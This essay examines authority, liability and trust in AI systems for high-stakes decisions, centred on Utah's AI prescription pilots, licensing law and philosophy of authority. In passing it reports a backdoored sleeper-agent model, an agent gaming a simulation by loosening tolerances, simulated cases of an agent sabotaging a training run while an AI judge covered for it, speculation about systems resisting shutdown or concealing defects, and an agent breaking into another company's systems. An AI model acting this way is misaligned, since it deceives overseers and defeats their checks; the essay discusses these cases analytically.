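# Authority and liability as reasons to trust AI systems with high-stakes decisions

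## What it means to trust an AI system with a high-stakes decision

Trusting an AI system with a decision means letting its answer take effect without working it out again. Hospitals, benefit offices, employers and car makers must choose whether to do this as AI systems move from drafting text to approving prescriptions, ranking job applicants and steering vehicles. The choice depends partly on how often the system is right, and otherwise on authority (who has the right to make the decision and to pass it on) and liability (who must answer for the harm when the decision is wrong).

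*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty when someone has assessed the risk and put bounds on it. Under this definition, a clinic that recalculates every dose its software proposes is using the software as a second opinion and is not yet trusting it with anything, because it accepts no dose unchecked. Someone has to assess the risk before setting safeguards, because safeguards come in degrees, such as how many cases a person checks or how large a change needs approval, and nobody can choose the degree without some estimate of what could go wrong. If the estimate is far too low, the safeguards will be too weak.

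In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce described the programme as the first of its kind to be approved by a US state (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Three more pilots followed in October, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI's software also renews prescriptions, Expect Fitness's software plans pelvic-floor physical therapy, and Nolla Health's software issues first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Each pilot runs under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract under which regulators don't enforce named rules against a supervised AI pilot. A hypothetical service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year and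 made a mistake in one per thousand would make 100 mistakes a year.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when a wrong answer can do serious harm that is hard to undo and falls on people other than the one deciding. These features come in degrees, and a decision can have some without the others. An employer who wrongly rejects an applicant, for example, can correct the mistake before hiring someone else but can do very little afterward.

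The stakes of a prescription can vary greatly with the drug, even when an AI system does roughly the same thing each time, as in the Nolla and Doctronic pilots, where the software sends an order to a pharmacy. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argued that the most likely side effects of its acne treatments are redness, dryness or peeling, according to the health news service HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Doctronic's list began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions, as Mello (2026) noted in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. For a time it included flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that can itself provoke dangerous ones, so a bad order could kill someone. The state has since removed flecainide from the list.

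The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which negotiates these agreements, has a similar rule of thumb. It explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and as that harm gets harder to undo. So far it has kept controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients out of the prescribing pilots. DeBardeleben also considers how likely anyone is to notice the failure. A renewal that makes a patient sick the next morning will probably get noticed. One that continues a blood-pressure tablet for a year after the patient's kidneys have stopped clearing it properly may go unnoticed until harm that doctors could have reversed in the first week has become permanent.

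Who the decision affects also matters. An investor who lets software pick shares risks their own savings, but a benefits officer who lets software stop payments risks the rent of a claimant who never chose the software and may not know it exists. One doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's patients, but a shared system can harm many more people because it repeats its mistake wherever the same circumstances come up. In the imagined renewal service, a single misread field could affect every patient taking a particular drug.

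### Advising, acting under review and acting alone

How much an organisation is trusting a system also depends on what happens between the system's output and its effect on someone.

At University of Utah Health, an AI tool went through a young patient's long medical record and flagged that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before the age of 40. The surgeon Jim Hotaling spoke with the patient and confirmed the history, and the patient then received treatment for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem, as the broadcaster Fox 13 reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. This is a system that advises. Had the flag been wrong, the cost would have been one conversation. (A tool that fails to flag something can do more damage, if doctors have come to rely on it and stopped reading the record themselves.)

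A system that acts under review produces a finished decision, which a person then reviews. About three months after its launch, Doctronic's software still needed a licensed practitioner to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The review is meaningful when a qualified person judges the specific output before it takes effect and has the power to change or reject it.

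A system acts alone when its output takes effect before anyone reviews it, even if someone reviews it later. In Nolla's pilot, the software is supposed to start acting alone with patient 101. According to HealthDay, a physician checks each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the software sends the prescription itself and a physician reads it within the week, by which time the patient may have been using the cream for days. After that, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%. These later checks can reveal a pattern of errors and prompt a call to the patient, but they can't stop the first dose. At the imagined service, with a 10% sample, physicians would see 10,000 renewals a year and never see the other 90,000.

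DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that people tend to miss the move from advice to control because they picture AI as a chat window. His example is an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent can read the diagnostics, change the settings and resubmit the run. It could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that showed a problem, but either change would hide what the scientists most needed to know. If the same system could only advise, a physicist would at least have the chance to read the bad suggestion before anything ran.

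### Competence and standing

An unlicensed surgeon might get better results than almost any other surgeon, while a licensed one gets mediocre results. A patient who cared only about the outcome might well prefer the unlicensed surgeon. But a hospital can legally let only the licensed surgeon operate, and if the unlicensed one operates anyway, the operation breaks the law even if it goes perfectly.

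A gifted surgeon has competence, which for an AI system means how reliably it reaches correct decisions in the conditions where people use it. A licensed surgeon has standing, which is the recognised right to make decisions that bind or affect others, whatever the decider's skill. Licensing boards set examinations so that people with standing will have at least some competence, but operating well for years without a licence does not earn a surgeon one, and being licensed does not improve their technique. Standing places the surgeon in an arrangement that other people can use. Someone with the power to decide has accepted this person as a surgeon, a harmed patient knows where to complain, and the board can take the licence away.

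In medicine, a person can be competent to make a decision without having the authority to make it. Pharmacists know a great deal about drugs, but as Mello points out, only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, and pharmacists generally do not qualify. State and federal laws don't permit AI programs to handle prescriptions either, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to step in. Raising a renewal system's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% would not have removed the need for a waiver, because greater accuracy does not change who may lawfully prescribe.

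Some objections to the Utah pilots are about competence, and others are about who should have a say. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told reporters that AI practising on its own would have to meet very high standards and that he did not think it could. His doubt is mainly about competence, and good enough results would resolve it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board warned that the Doctronic pilot put residents at risk, but it also protested that nobody had consulted it. Safety data can't resolve that second complaint, and consulting the board would not by itself have made any renewal safer.

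### Delegation and liability

Most people who exercise authority at work got it from someone else. Delegated authority is a right to act that its holder has passed on within stated limits, and the person or body the delegate acts for is the principal. Suppose a physician writes a protocol that lets a nurse renew blood-pressure tablets for stable patients. The physician is the principal, and the nurse may renew only what the protocol covers. If the clinic's receptionist wrote an equally sensible protocol, it would have no force, because the receptionist has no right to prescribe and so cannot pass one on.

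AI systems involve two more parties. The developer is the organisation that builds the system or the model inside it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system for real decisions. Doctronic is both. A hospital that bought a renewal tool would be only the deployer, and if the vendor had built the tool on another company's language model, the tool would have two developers. The deployer may not have the right to delegate the decision. A hospital buys the software, for example, but the right to prescribe belongs to its licensed clinicians.

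A nurse who ignores the protocol knows beforehand that they may lose their job or professional registration. Software faces no such loss. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but DeBardeleben regards that as engineering feedback rather than a penalty that weighs on the decision-maker. The people and organisations around the system bear the consequences. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

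Liability is the law's main way of deciding which of those people and organisations bear the cost. It is a legal duty to pay for harm, or otherwise answer for it, and it takes several forms:

- Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. A clinic that kept using a renewal tool after its pharmacists had reported repeated errors would be an obvious candidate.
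- Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. A company that blasts rock, for example, may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however careful it was.
- Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another committed while acting for it, as when a hospital pays for the mistake of a nurse it employs.
- Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product that causes harm, such as an infusion pump that delivers twice the dose on its display.

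One injury can give rise to several of these claims against different defendants. The claims can affect an AI system only through the organisations behind it. The prospect of paying damages may lead a deployer to add a check or narrow the system's permissions, but as DeBardeleben observes, people can know who pays after a failure without knowing what would have stopped the action.

### What "only partly understood" means

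Anyone can read the rules of an old-fashioned dosage calculator and work out what it will recommend for any patient and why. Nobody can do this with a large AI model. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and researchers then have to find out what those numbers do. People specify how models learn, but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of models' internal workings).

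An opaque system, in this sense, is one whose outputs people can measure but whose internal workings they only partly understand. Secrecy is a separate problem, because a company can hide a simple formula, and a large model would still be opaque even if the company published every number inside it.

Measuring behaviour is the easier part. Testers give the system cases with known answers and count how often it gets them right, which gives an error rate for cases like those. That rate may not hold for other cases, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models can give identical answers for different reasons, one of them relying on a brittle shortcut. A renewal model might approve a request because the patient's kidney results are fine, or because requests from that clinic were nearly always fine in its training data, and a test at that clinic would not show which. Tests also can't confirm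 that a model is unable to do something, only that it is able to. If the developer later updates the model, the test results apply to the old version.

A 2024 experiment recounted in the survey shows how misleading good test results can be. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Anyone who tested it only with 2023 in the instructions would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, probably because the model behaved well whenever the 2024 trigger was absent, so the training had nothing to correct. In follow-up work, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where 100% means perfect separation.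 The classifier could therefore detect a problem that ordinary testing could miss, but it didn't remove the trigger.

Researchers can record any internal value of an AI model and change it to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. In this way they can find, for instance, a component that retrieves facts about Paris, but they usually can't establish whether it does so alone or is one of several that contribute. Most methods for tracing a computation explain a single token (a word or a piece of one), while a model that reasons its way to a prescription may produce hundreds. Preparing one type of analysis tool for a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues describe doing the same for the far larger frontier models as intractable for now. They consider these open problems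 rather than permanent barriers.

Deployers are often in a worse position than developers to judge a system. A hospital that reaches a model through another company's interface typically has no access to the model's internal activity, so it can only test the model's behavior. It could find that the system agreed with its physicians on 99 of every 100 test cases. The developer might also be able to identify components that respond to drug interactions, but neither the developer nor the hospital could use those components to work out what the system will do with the next patient.

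## Naming what the trust rests on

A hospital that cannot predict a renewal system's next answer might use it anyway, on the grounds that it cannot read its doctors' brains either. Nobody scans a cardiologist before letting her prescribe. Patients take the tablets because a medical school trained her, a board licensed her, and the board or a court can call her to account if she is careless. Someone could defend an opaque AI system in the same way:

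1. People reasonably trust doctors and pilots without understanding how their brains reach decisions.
2. This trust is reasonable because institutions license doctors and pilots and hold them to account.
3. Institutions can license AI systems and hold them to account in the same way.
4. So people can reasonably trust a licensed and accountable AI system without understanding how it reaches decisions.

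The conclusion follows only if licensing and accountability are all, or nearly all, of the reason for trusting doctors. If something else also makes doctors trustworthy, software might lack it.

### Testing the analogy with doctors and pilots

Premise 1 is hard to deny as a description. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier observed that people hand their bodily safety to pilots, drivers and doctors and hardly feel reckless doing it. But patients who know nothing about a doctor's neurons still know a lot about how doctors think, because doctors are people. Baier describes a babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. However kind his motives, he has gone beyond what the parents trusted him to do. Most babysitters don't need a rule against painting, because people pick up unstated limits from one another. A deployer can't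 assume that an opaque system has picked up a limit that nobody wrote down or tested.

People also know roughly which human skills go together. A surgeon who can repair a heart valve can almost certainly close a cut. AI performance is less even, and a model may manage one task but fail another that looks equally hard. DeBardeleben calls this the "jagged technological frontier", a term from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. So patients can reasonably trust doctors without knowing how their brains work, but partly because they already understand doctors in other ways.

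According to Premise 2, institutions make the trust reasonable, and DeBardeleben largely agrees. He argues that confidence in a physician is partly confidence in the profession and the hospital, both backed by law. Confidence in a pilot depends on the organisations that train pilots and investigate incidents. But institutions aren't the only reason for trust. A pilot would also die in a crash, and many doctors would look after their patients carefully even if every medical board closed.

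Premise 3, that institutions can treat AI systems the same way, is partly true. A regulator could run a renewal system through 10,000 invented patient records before launch and again after every update, which no board could ask of a physician, although the system's uneven skills make it harder to extend the results to cases outside the test. A regulator can also withdraw the system, stopping every copy on the same day, and a harmed patient can seek payment from the company. But a medical board also influences doctors who never come before it, because they know what it could do to them, and nothing comparable happens inside the software.

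### Why liability does not deter the system itself

DeBardeleben replies to the analogy by arguing that this missing influence matters. Accountability asymmetry is largely about timing. Suppose a renewal system approves a drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Afterward, the patient may sue, the deployer may pay, and the developer may retrain the model. The prospect of that lawsuit could have influenced the deployer's staff months earlier, when they chose which drugs to include, but it could not have influenced the system as it processed the patient's record.

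A person tempted by a shortcut feels the threat to her career while she is still deciding. DeBardeleben accepts that this pressure is often weak and sometimes unfair, and that many AI systems will do better than many people. His argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

A more capable model would not supply the missing pressure. A system has to predict the effects of its actions in order to plan. But an agent trying to fix a failed simulation may predict that a looser tolerance will hide a modelling error and still choose the looser tolerance, if its training or instructions reward finishing the job. Better prediction may also help it find a shortcut that causes problems later.

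The missing deterrent matters more for some mistakes than for others. A tired doctor who misreads 15 milligrams as 50 is not weighing the risk of a lawsuit, so that risk probably does little to prevent the slip. Its absence therefore matters little when software makes the same slip. It matters more when a shortcut would complete the task. If a company scores its renewal system on the number of requests completed, the system might come to treat an unanswered question about side effects as a "no". A nurse under the same pressure would have a personal reason to stop and ask.

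### Alignment, accountability, liability and limits

DeBardeleben separates four safeguards that people sometimes offer as substitutes for one another. Alignment is the training and control that steer a model toward the behaviour its developers intend. Accountability makes a person's future depend on how they use their authority. Liability gives organisations a reason to prevent harm and repair it. He uses "structural trust" to mean limits on what the system can change, together with review and a way to undo mistakes. The table applies his distinctions to the imagined renewal service.

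| Safeguard | What it acts on | What it could do at the renewal service | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Make the system more likely to refuse when a kidney result is missing | Gives the system nothing to lose if it approves anyway |
| Accountability | People with authority | Give the supervising physician a personal reason to read records carefully | Does not carry over to the software |
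| Liability | The deployer or developer | Give the company a reason to test its drug list and compensate patients | Affects the system only through the company's choices |
| Limits and review | The system's permissions and surroundings | Stop the system from raising a dose or adding a drug | Does not make the software answerable to anyone |

An organisation can have one of these grounds for trust and still need another. DeBardeleben recounts that when Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported little misaligned behaviour but warned that the models' hacking skills could do serious damage without safeguards. It therefore offered the less restricted Mythos only through a programme for approved users. The good alignment result showed how the model tended to behave, but Anthropic still had to decide who could use it and for what.

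As a limit on AI systems, DeBardeleben proposes that no component should be the only approver and auditor of an action it suggests. One component might draft a renewal, and another, working from different information, might check it. A gate would hold sensitive requests for extra approval, and an auditor would later review the whole run for signs that checks were weakening. Running the same model twice doesn't count as an independent check. In a set of simulated cases from Anthropic, an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge that reviewed the record declined to report it because it shared the objection. DeBardeleben claims only that separate roles reduce the risk, since components from different companies can still share a blind spot.

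### The objection from autopilots and medical devices

Passengers rely on autopilots and patients rely on infusion pumps every day without expecting the devices themselves to be accountable or fear lawsuits. Regulators approve the devices, and companies pay when they are defective. If that is enough to justify trusting a pump, it might be enough for an AI system that prescribes drugs, and requiring the system itself to be accountable looks like a mistake.

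DeBardeleben raises this objection himself and thinks it is partly right. He doesn't want to turn the model into a legal person or take blame away from the deployer. He answers that a company's responsibility has to show up in the deployment before anything goes wrong, as controls that prevent bad actions and records that let people review them. Without those controls, liability mostly determines what happens after the harm. Meeting this requirement might take very little for a tool that only reads and summarises, but it takes a lot more for one that can change settings and submit the job.

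So the two sides agree about who is responsible, and the remaining question is whether an AI system is enough like a pump for the same methods to work. A pump can deliver a drug too fast, too slowly or not at all, and engineers can design a safeguard against each failure. Nobody can list all the ways an AI agent that reads records, sends messages and places orders might fail. An AI system therefore becomes more like a pump as the deployer narrows what it may do. Software that can only renew an existing prescription from a fixed list is fairly similar to one.

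This suggests a way to repair premise 3. Institutions can approve an AI system for a narrow task, hold the deployer to account, and require limits that work even though nothing deters the system. The repaired argument supports trusting that arrangement for that task, but not trusting the system in general, the way a patient might trust a good doctor with whatever comes up.

### Could an AI system itself be liable?

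If the consequences fall on the wrong party, another remedy would be to make the system bear them. Mady Delvaux's draft report of May 31, 2016, for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs proposed that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" with their own rights and obligations, including a duty to make good any damage they caused.

Legal personhood for an AI system has a precedent in companies, which can own property, sue and pay damages without being conscious. It would also make legal claims simpler for some victims. A patient harmed by a tool with two developers and a separate deployer would have one defendant, the AI system, and might not need to prove which organisation made the mistake.

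Software owns nothing, so an AI system held liable would be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes) unless someone funded it. Suppose the company behind the imagined renewal service registered its system as an electronic person and gave it $1 million. If ten of the year's 100 mistakes caused injuries worth $300,000 each, the patients would be owed $3 million. They would recover a third of that, and the company that earned the fees would owe nothing more.

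Companies have used legal persons this way before. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split a fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum required insurance. A man injured by one of the cabs sought damages from the owner personally, but the state's highest court held that splitting the fleet did not by itself make the owner liable. Compulsory insurance could prevent the shortfall, but the deployer would presumably buy the policy, and a law could require that without creating a new kind of legal person.

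The threat of losing money might not deter an electronic person, even a well-funded one. DeBardeleben thinks future systems could in principle develop a lasting interest in staying in operation or keeping a good reputation, which penalties could then threaten. But most systems in use today have no lasting preferences about themselves, and a language model often carries nothing over from one call to the next unless developers add a memory.

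Building in such an interest could also backfire. A system with a strong drive to keep its authority might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. At a renewal service, it might conceal a misread field, which could be the defect pharmacists most need to hear about. Punishment would help only if people could impose it reliably without giving the system new reasons to evade them. DeBardeleben also objects to saying a model "went rogue", as in accounts of the OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because the phrase draws attention away from the people who set the conditions. Giving the model its own legal liability could also draw attention away from those people.

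### Trusting the software and trusting the firm

If liability stays with firms, patients need to know what they are trusting the firm to do and what they are only counting on the software to do. Baier separates trust from mere reliance. A shopper with nowhere else to go may keep relying on the local shop after someone has poisoned food there, even though she no longer trusts it. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's good will, which is why someone who trusts can be betrayed and not merely disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

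In *Trust*, a later lecture, Baier adds a belief in the other party's competence to the belief in their good will, and argues that the two together make people willing to leave matters to someone's discretion. Patients can hold beliefs about a renewal system's competence. Good will is harder to find in such a system, so in Baier's terms patients rely on the software roughly as the neighbours relied on Kant. DeBardeleben's definition of trust does not mention good will, and Baier would probably call much of what it covers reliance.

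Baier does allow that people can trust artificial persons such as firms and nations. A patient could therefore trust a company to look after her medication and merely rely on its software. The two need different evidence, because a low error rate on test cases supports relying on the software but doesn't show that the company would disclose a rise in errors. Baier warns that discretion makes abuse easy to disguise, since a surgeon can pass off careless work as an honest judgement that turned out badly. A company that decides which drugs to include and which complaints to investigate could disguise abuse in a similar way.

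The political scientist Russell Hardin had a less demanding idea of trust that doesn't require good will. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he describes it as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, and you have that interest because you value our continuing relationship. The research project InterPARES Trust quotes this passage in its terminology.

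Liability can give a deployer an interest of this kind. A company that must pay for a patient's injury has a financial reason to protect her kidneys, though how far that changes its conduct is an empirical question. A continuing relationship can also help, because the company loses money if a patient who renews every three months takes her business elsewhere. A job applicant rejected by software may never deal with the employer again, so the employer's interest in treating that applicant well would have to come almost entirely from liability.

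Baier would call this reliance. She notes that a shopper can count on a shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep the food safe, and can separately trust him to want his customers unharmed. The difference matters when nobody will trace the harm. If a drug slowly damages patients in a way that looks like their original disease, few will sue, and a company that cares only about lawsuits has little reason to investigate. Critics of Hardin have similarly argued that people are often trustworthy because of their character, not because of any reward or sanction. Nys (2015), in *Autonomy, Trust, and Respect*, also criticises Hardin, but uses his account to raise a question for medical ethics about what good reasons anyone has for trusting someone. If a patient's only reason for trust is the company's liability, that reason covers only the harms people notice and claim for.

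### When being right supports a right to decide

Liability may give a company a reason to decide well, but it doesn't explain why anyone should accept the decision. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), defends and revises an account that he calls the service conception, on which authority is justified by what it does for the people under it. It has two conditions:

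- The normal justification thesis: a person would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by working from those reasons directly.
- The independence condition: on this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

Raz also holds that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it depends on rather than simply adding to them. A patient who weighs her doctor's verdict against her own hunches is taking advice, and she treats the doctor as an authority only once she stops weighing and follows the verdict.

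On this account, competence can support standing, although an example about unlicensed surgeons might seem to rule that out. But the service must do better than each person would do alone, so a good average is not enough. Suppose that patients who decided for themselves whether to continue a drug would get it wrong 50 times in 1,000. The imagined service makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 renewals, or one in 1,000, so it seems to pass Raz's test easily. Now suppose that 80 of those mistakes fall among the 1,000 renewals for patients with kidney disease. Those patients would make only 50 mistakes on their own, so on Raz's test the service has no claim to authority over them. For everyone else, it makes 20 mistakes in 99,000 renewals, and its claim is very strong.

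Many philosophers think this makes authority too easy to get. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me* denies that being smarter gives anyone a right to tell others what to do. A neighbour who is brilliant with money may be able to improve my finances, but she can't order me to cancel a holiday. Stephen Darwall holds that authority can be justified only from the standpoint people take when they make and acknowledge moral demands on one another. On that view, accuracy alone could never make software an authority, though someone with authority might still have good reason to use it.

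The objection seems right about licensed decisions, such as the renewals that required a waiver from Utah. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) similarly treats the legitimacy of a delegation as a separate test from the system's reliability. A reliable system can fail the legitimacy test if its power to act came from a default setting that the user never really chose.

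Raz's independence condition also rules out deferring to a system on some decisions, however accurate it is. Most people should want the correct answer about whether two drugs interact dangerously, whoever provides it. But many patients would rather decide for themselves whether to continue a treatment that adds two months of life and makes them miserable, even if they might decide badly. A single prescription renewal can involve both types of question. The software may be able to establish that a blood-pressure tablet is safe, but the patient has to say whether taking it is worth the dizziness.

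There may also be decisions that another human, not the person affected, should make. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, or someone refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for their particular life. An AI system that reached the same verdict as the experts would still not give them that. The argument is weak for a routine refill and much stronger for a refusal that ends treatment. It also counts against a human official who signs the refusal without reading the file. Susienka would let public deliberation settle which decisions carry a right to a human decision-maker.

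### How willing people are to grant algorithms authority

Philosophers can say when people should defer, but surveys are needed to find out when they do. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, use "algority" for a person's tendency to give algorithms the kind of authority they might otherwise give human experts. They first recruited computer science students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, then expanded the sample through referrals, in two rounds between November 2022 and January 2024. The questionnaire was completed by 610 people in Italy, over 60% of whom were under 26.

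The questionnaire measured trust in automation, belief that automated systems perform almost perfectly, and respect for authority and tradition. Respondents then read about several situations and said who should decide in each. In one, the respondent is falsely accused of a crime and can choose a judge, a jury, an AI system that calculates the probability of guilt, or a group of people who use such a system. Others involved a life-changing job interview, a mortgage application, and a drive where the navigation system and a friend give different directions.

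People who trusted automation more were somewhat more willing to defer to AI. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, trust had a correlation of 0.26 with favouring the replacement of experts, 0.18 with accepting AI in the criminal case and 0.16 with accepting it for the mortgage. These relationships are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in respondents' rankings. When Milella and Cabitza divided respondents into higher-trust and lower-trust groups, the groups hardly differed on whether a more accurate AI system should replace experts in a high-risk task.

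People with more respect for authority were slightly less willing to have AI judge the criminal case (a correlation of −0.11). This is consistent with the idea that some of them may see a court's authority as more than skill at reaching correct verdicts, but the correlation is too weak to establish it. Milella and Cabitza report that combinations of people and AI, such as human judges who use AI, were a preferred model. In the criminal case, respondents who chose a combination trusted automation slightly more than those who chose humans alone.

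Milella and Cabitza caution that their correlations don't show what causes people to defer and that their sample of young Italians may not represent other people. The respondents were also imagining these decisions, between 2022 and 2024, when far fewer people had dealt with an AI system that could act alone. A better survey might help a deployer predict whether patients would accept a renewal service, but it wouldn't show whether the deployer had the right to run one. Even if all 610 respondents had chosen the AI system for their criminal trial, it would have had no power to convict them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, when legitimacy concerns why those in control of a system are entitled to make its decisions.

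## Checking whether the decision may be handed to a machine

An organisation that wants software to make a decision can check whether it is entitled to arrange this by asking four questions in order:

1. Who holds the power to make the decision now?
2. May that holder pass the power on?
3. May it pass to something that is not a person?
4. Does the person affected have a right to a human decision?

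None of these questions asks how accurate the software is, though good results may persuade a legislature to change one of the answers.

The power to make a decision often belongs to someone other than the people who use it every day. A benefits statute, for example, usually gives the power to stop a payment to a minister or department head, and the officer handling the claim acts on that person's behalf. Common-law courts presume that a person given a power by a legislature must use it personally unless the statute allows otherwise, but they allow some exceptions out of necessity. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal let civil servants decide in a minister's name, because no minister could decide everything and the minister still had to answer to Parliament for the results.

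Judges have disagreed about whether a computer's output can be a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter telling a taxpayer that about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. After he paid, the tax office said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. Two of the three appeal judges agreed with the tax office. The two judges held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process, and that no officer had done so about the interest. The third judge thought this view was out of date, given how much agencies now automate.

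A legislature can settle in advance whether a machine may make a decision. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. German law allows a fully automatic administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and an official would have no discretion. Under that rule, software might calculate a tax bill but could not decide whether a family's hardship justified waiving it.

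### Decisions that need a licence

Licensing laws reserve some acts for people who have passed examinations and whom a board can discipline. Patients usually can't judge a prescriber's skill. A physician who cuts corners to please an employer risks losing the right to practise anywhere. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, told Utah's AI office that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a professional's ethical duties. It worried that licensed clinicians would remain liable while AI companies tried to avoid the same accountability.

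The argument against licensing is that it makes care scarce and expensive. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that medical licensing did more to protect doctors' incomes than to protect patients. In Utah, Dan Liljenquist of the hospital group Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Doctronic charged $4 per prescription renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300, HealthDay reported, while Nolla's acne app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month.

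Withholding a more accurate system also causes mistakes. Suppose physicians handling the imagined service's 100,000 renewals would make 300 mistakes a year, against the software's 100. Reserving renewals for physicians would then cause 200 extra mistakes a year. It would also harm patients who ran out of tablets while waiting for an appointment, and a count of mistaken renewals would not include them. If physicians would make only 80 mistakes a year, reserving renewals for them would prevent 20.

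A licence could justify 200 extra mistakes only if it provided something that the count leaves out, such as a prescriber who can refuse a company's instructions. That seems possible for a new system whose mistakes nobody has studied for long, but it gets harder to believe as evidence accumulates. Legislatures have also changed who may prescribe before, for instance by adding nurse practitioners. So the rule that only licensed people may prescribe looks more like a default that a legislature should revisit than a permanent bar.

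California's Physicians Make Decisions Act is narrower. Since January 2025, it has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

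The ban on software covers only decisions that go against the patient. This makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal saves it money and can deprive the patient of treatment. The insurer can still have software sort the requests and recommend an answer, so California loses little of whatever accuracy the software adds. The main drawbacks are the time clinicians spend and the cases where a clinician overrules a correct recommendation.

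A bigger worry is that a clinician may sign without deciding anything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's requirement to consider the patient's circumstances forbids this, but a regulator would have to check how long reviews take to know whether insurers comply.

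### The Utah medical board's objections

In Utah, the argument was about who could lift a rule that reserves work for licence holders. The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic's AI prescription pilot only after it had started. At a meeting in March 2026, several members said the pilot was essentially practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The chair, Alan Smith, said he was afraid nothing would happen until there were deaths. On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office, urging it to suspend the pilot immediately.

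The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the professional licensing division and the AI office wrote that a 2024 statute let the state temporarily waive rules to test AI, that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the board's role was advisory.

In its letter, the board objected on grounds of both competence and standing, sometimes in the same sentence. It wrote that refills were reserved for licensed practitioners "for critical safety and clinical reasons". The reservation concerns standing, but the reasons given for it concern competence. Someone with the power to lift the reservation could do so even if those reasons still held.

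On competence, the board argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that without one a patient could stay on outdated treatment for years. The state answered that the software had to screen for side effects, interactions and allergies and pass complex cases to a physician. A physician was also approving every refill before it reached a pharmacy. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was objecting to a system meant to renew prescriptions with less and less review, and physicians' approvals in April could not show how the software would perform without them.

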